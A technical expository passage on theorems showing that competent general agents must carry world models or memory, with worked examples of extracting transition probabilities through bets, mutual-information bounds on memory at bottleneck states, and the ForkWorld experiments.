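√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and the door closes again after each attempt. The robot gets a choice between two tasks:

- Switch on a red lamp, then push the door ten times and open it at most k times.
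- Switch on a blue lamp, then push the door ten times and open it more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier task, and the lamp reveals its choice.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

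An optimal robot switches from blue to red at k = 3. Subtracting one half from the switching point and dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. If the robot is allowed a δ of 0.2, it may choose the worse task when the two are nearly equal, so the switch can come at 29, 30 or 31. The general formula gives a looser guarantee for this case, that the error is at most 0.05. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition model.

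The agent never has to report a probability, and nobody needs to inspect its internals. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, contrary to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Their conclusion is reasonable for agents that accept any goal of great depth, but the theorem doesn't apply to Brooks's robots, which had only a few fixed activities.

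Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. As the agent's training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error of the extracted probabilities at depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034. The method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the agent was built to learn an explicit transition model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

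### Agents with only one-step goals

The result does not hold for goals that the agent must achieve with its very next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for all such goals puts no limit on any single transition probability. If every action in a world has the same effects, then every policy is optimal, whatever those effects are. Someone who sees only the policy can therefore never rule out such a world, so each probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

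Such a policy can carry information about the world even if it puts no bound on the probabilities. Suppose two levers open a door with unknown probabilities, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An optimal agent pulls the left lever, so an observer learns that the left lever is at least as good as the right one. This is 1 bit of information, because either order was equally likely. The left lever's expected probability rises from ½ to ⅔, but any value between 0 and 1 is still possible.

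### How much a single optimal policy carries

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this kind of information in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent has one fixed reward, which depends on the state and is not the same in all states. It sees the full state and has no memory, so its policy is a table with one action for each state. Before seeing the policy, the observer regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. With n states and m actions, the optimal policy then carries exactly

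n log₂ m

bits about the environment. Ten states and four actions give 10 × 2 = 20 bits. The result holds for rewards over a limited time, discounted rewards and long-run averages.

The proof relies on counting the possible policy tables, of which there are mⁿ, or about a million in this example. If a table is optimal in some world, swapping the effects of two actions in one state produces another world, in which the table with those actions swapped in that state is optimal. Such swaps can turn any table into any other without changing the volume of the set of worlds, so each table is optimal in an equal share of all worlds. Ties occur only in a set of worlds with zero volume. Learning which table is optimal therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in mⁿ, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

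These 20 bits are a very incomplete description of the world. They specify only the best action in each state, whereas the full transition rules require 360 independent probabilities. The figure is also defined across a collection of worlds, each paired with its own optimal policy. A single policy table in a single world has no mutual information with anything, because neither the table nor the world varies.

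R for the current state is zero in all of these agents because they observe the whole state and have no memory. The information is in the table. Brooks wanted robots with a fixed response to each situation, and such a robot could carry all 20 bits, so the result does not show that he was wrong about internal models.

### Random policies and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For policies that can be random, the proof requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that chose between the two lamps by tossing a coin would reveal nothing through its choices but still succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent.

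Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough. The robot might choose between opening the door on its first push, which has probability p, and failing to open it on s pushes in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ. With p = 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.34 and four have probability 0.24, so an optimal robot chooses the failures when s = 3 and the opening when s = 4. From this change alone, an observer can calculate that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

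The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, the agent in the proof moves at random, which eventually brings it to the door as often as necessary. It may complete its task without ever finding out that it has. Only its first choice has to be right, and for that it has to know which task it is more likely to complete. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on unlimited time and on goals about the true states of the world. If goals concern only what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, an optimal agent does not need to know how the world works.

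*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines competence by observations instead. Each test consists of a fixed series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. Its regret is how far its success rate falls below the best achievable rate, as a fraction of that best rate. Only the average regret has to be low, so the agent can fail badly at some tests.

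Simple bets reveal little about the agent's probabilities. An agent that considers a result 60 percent likely bets the same way as one that considers it 90 percent likely, and Nayebi proves that even perfect bets do not generally determine the predictive state. Offering a lottery as an alternative solves this. If the agent prefers the test to a 65 percent lottery but not to a 75 percent one, it must put the result's probability at about 70 percent. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

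2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

Ten lotteries and no regret give a typical error of at most 0.05.

Another of Nayebi's theorems applies directly to memory. Take two histories that end with the same observation, and a test whose result has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. If M is the same after both histories, the agent has to bet the same way in both cases, and will do badly in at least one of them. Its average regret over the pair is at least

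2γ / (1 + 2γ)

The drifting block that reverses before one step in ten reaches this limit exactly. Two histories end with the block in cell 2, but it has just moved left in the first and right in the second. The chance that it will next appear in cell 1 is 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second, so γ is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.44. An agent that has forgotten the direction wins half of its bets, while the best agent wins 90 percent, so the forgetful agent's regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44.

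### When memory must differ at the same observed state

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves the result closest to R. The paper's agent sees the current state of the world, but not which of several "domains" it is in. The domain affects what actions do and stays the same throughout an episode. The agent computes its internal state M from its history, including the current observation, and chooses actions based only on M and its goal.

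Two domains share a bottleneck if good agents pass through the same observed state in both, but need different actions there. The theorem uses these quantities:

- ρ is the lowest probability with which a nearly optimal agent reaches the bottleneck.
- g is the smallest loss in value from choosing a wrong action there.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and t is the time at which the agent arrives.
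- ε is the most by which the agent's value falls short of the best possible in any domain, for any goal.

The proof first limits how often the agent can choose wrongly. Each wrong action at the bottleneck costs at least g, discounted by γᵗ, and the agent is there with probability at least ρ. If its total loss is at most ε, the probability of a wrong action when it is there is at most

η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

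Call the domains 1 and 2, with η₁ and η₂ for their limits. At the bottleneck, the agent chooses an action that suits domain 1 with probability at least 1 − η₁ when it is in domain 1, and at most η₂ when it is in domain 2. In both cases it applies the same rule to M, so the difference must come from M. The total variation distance TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No fixed rule can turn two distributions of M into action probabilities that differ by more than this distance, so

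TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂

Suppose an agent always reaches the bottleneck, a wrong action there lowers its return from that point by 1, the discount on arrival is 0.9 and the agent's shortfall is at most 0.09. Each η is then 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, and TV is at least 0.8. If the journey is longer and the discount is 0.5, each η rises to 0.18 and the guarantee weakens to a TV of at least 0.64, because later mistakes lower the agent's return less.

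### From memory separation to a lower bound on R

To express this result in bits, let D be the domain, and suppose both domains are equally common among visits to the bottleneck state s. An observer who sees M and makes the best possible guess about D will be wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. With TV = 0.8, this is 0.1. The guess cannot contain more information about D than M does, and a guess that is wrong one time in ten leaves at most h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, where

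h(x) = x log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) log₂[1/(1 − x)]

Since D had 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with,

I(D;M|S=s) ≥ 1 − h((1 − TV)/2) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

This is a lower bound on R for the hidden domain at the bottleneck.

| Wrong actions in each domain, at most | TV, at least | Information in M about the domain, at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 25 percent | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 percent | 0.8 | 0.53 |
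| 5 percent | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0 percent | 1 | 1 |

Researchers usually report R as an average over all sensor states. If the bottleneck accounts for one record in ten and nothing is known about the others, we can guarantee only that the average is at least 0.053 bits. An agent can therefore have a low overall R and still remember what it needs at the one place where memory matters, so it is worth calculating R separately for such places.

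The guarantee also shrinks if one domain is more common. If nine visits in ten occur in the same domain, there are only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remove, and the same error rates guarantee about 0.21 bits.

The bound holds only if S is the current observation and M includes everything the agent retains from the past. If an investigator counts stacked frames or a transformer's whole context as part of S, R can be zero even though the agent satisfies the theorem.

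### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small simulated world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm, and the agent sees its position and which arm it must reach. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Any agent that picks an arm without knowing whether the controls are swapped, and sticks with its choice, succeeds half the time.

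An agent without memory succeeded 19 percent of the time, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back. An agent with three stacked frames reached 88 percent, and recurrent agents reached 75 to 78 percent. A recurrent agent that was also given the domain reached 78 percent, so the recurrent agents' remaining failures probably came from training difficulties rather than missing information.

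When the agents first arrived at the fork, a linear probe could not decode the domain from their internal states, because nothing in the corridor reveals it. After an agent entered one arm and returned, the probe identified the domain correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time for agents with memory and 50 percent of the time for the agent without it.

If the two domains are equally common, an accuracy of 97 percent implies at least 0.81 bits of information about the domain. But this may overstate what memory adds to the current observation. An agent that always pressed "up" first would return to the fork only if it had entered the wrong arm. It would return only in the swapped domain when its target was the upper arm, and only in the normal domain when its target was the lower arm. On return visits, the visible target would already reveal the domain, so a measurement of R should condition on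 the target as well as the position.

Strictly, ForkWorld does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, and that policy goes the right way on its first visit. An agent that starts without knowing the domain cannot come close to this in both domains. If a lamp in the corridor showed whether the controls were swapped, an agent could do so, and the theorem would then require it to retain that information until it reached the fork.

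The agent could still carry something very simple. If it has its target from the start, it can store the instruction "press down at the fork" instead of the fact that the controls are swapped. Both separate the domains equally well. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the target just before the fork, which would make the instruction wrong but leave the fact useful.

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem, on transition models, assumes that M is enough to predict the value of every action for a set of probe goals, each of which depends only on the next state. A decoder can then recover the approximate effects of each action from M. In ForkWorld, a decoder predicted the next position at the fork with an error of 17 percent for one recurrent agent, compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most common result. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.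 Good performance alone guarantees only that M separates the domains. The theorem's stronger conclusion depends on the assumption about probe goals, and predicting those values for every action is already close to predicting what the actions will do.

### From "extractable" to "represented"

The theorems place different kinds of information in different parts of an agent.

| Result | What competent agents must have | Where |
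|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem | A fixed response to each state | Policy |
| Internal model principle | A state estimate and transition model of the disturbance | Internal state and wiring |
| Extraction from multi-step goals | A transition model | Policy, across many goals |
| One optimal policy | The best action in each state | Policy, across many worlds |
| Bets after the same observation | Predictions that differ between histories | M |
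| Shared bottleneck | The hidden domain, where it affects the right action | M |

Richens and colleagues argue that if an agent's policy contains a world model, the agent must contain it too. The agent computes its choices from its activations, so any information recoverable from the choices must be in the activations. They add that their extraction procedure is the same for every agent, whereas with a trained probe it is unclear whether the model is in the agent or the probe. The extracted information also affects what the agent does, unlike a threat bit that the agent never uses.

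However, the information may exist only as a pattern across separate answers. Testing every transition in a world with 20 states and five actions, with 100 values of k for each, takes 200,000 bets. A table could list the right first action for each bet. Combined with Cifuentes's random movement, this table would be an agent that performs all the tasks in the proof. The table would contain each transition probability to within about one part in 100, because the value of k at which its answers switch depends on that probability. But no part of the agent would represent the probability itself, and the agent would not combine the probabilities to plan a route.

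Such a table plausibly could not cover everything a general agent does, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes notes. An agent that handles them all would have to compress its knowledge, and a transition model is an obvious way to do so. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the theorems do not prove it. They use only the much smaller set of bets, and they limit the agent's errors but not its size.

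Training might close this gap. If it favours simple functions, a network that learns many tasks may come to represent the hidden variables that the tasks share. But that would depend on how the network learns, and the theorems on policies assume nothing about learning.

Richens and colleagues also doubt that interventions can settle the question independently. They argue that requiring an agent to respond sensibly when its internal model is edited already assumes that it has a causal model, which risks circular reasoning. This would be a problem if researchers took the response for granted, but they test for it, and the test can fail, as it would for an agent that ignores its threat bit.

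The case for internal representation is strongest when the agent has to act on something it observed earlier. The theorems of Nayebi and of Yamin and colleagues concern situations where the current observation is the same but the correct response differs. A table of responses to observations cannot succeed there, so something in M has to differ between the situations. Nayebi stresses, however, that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.
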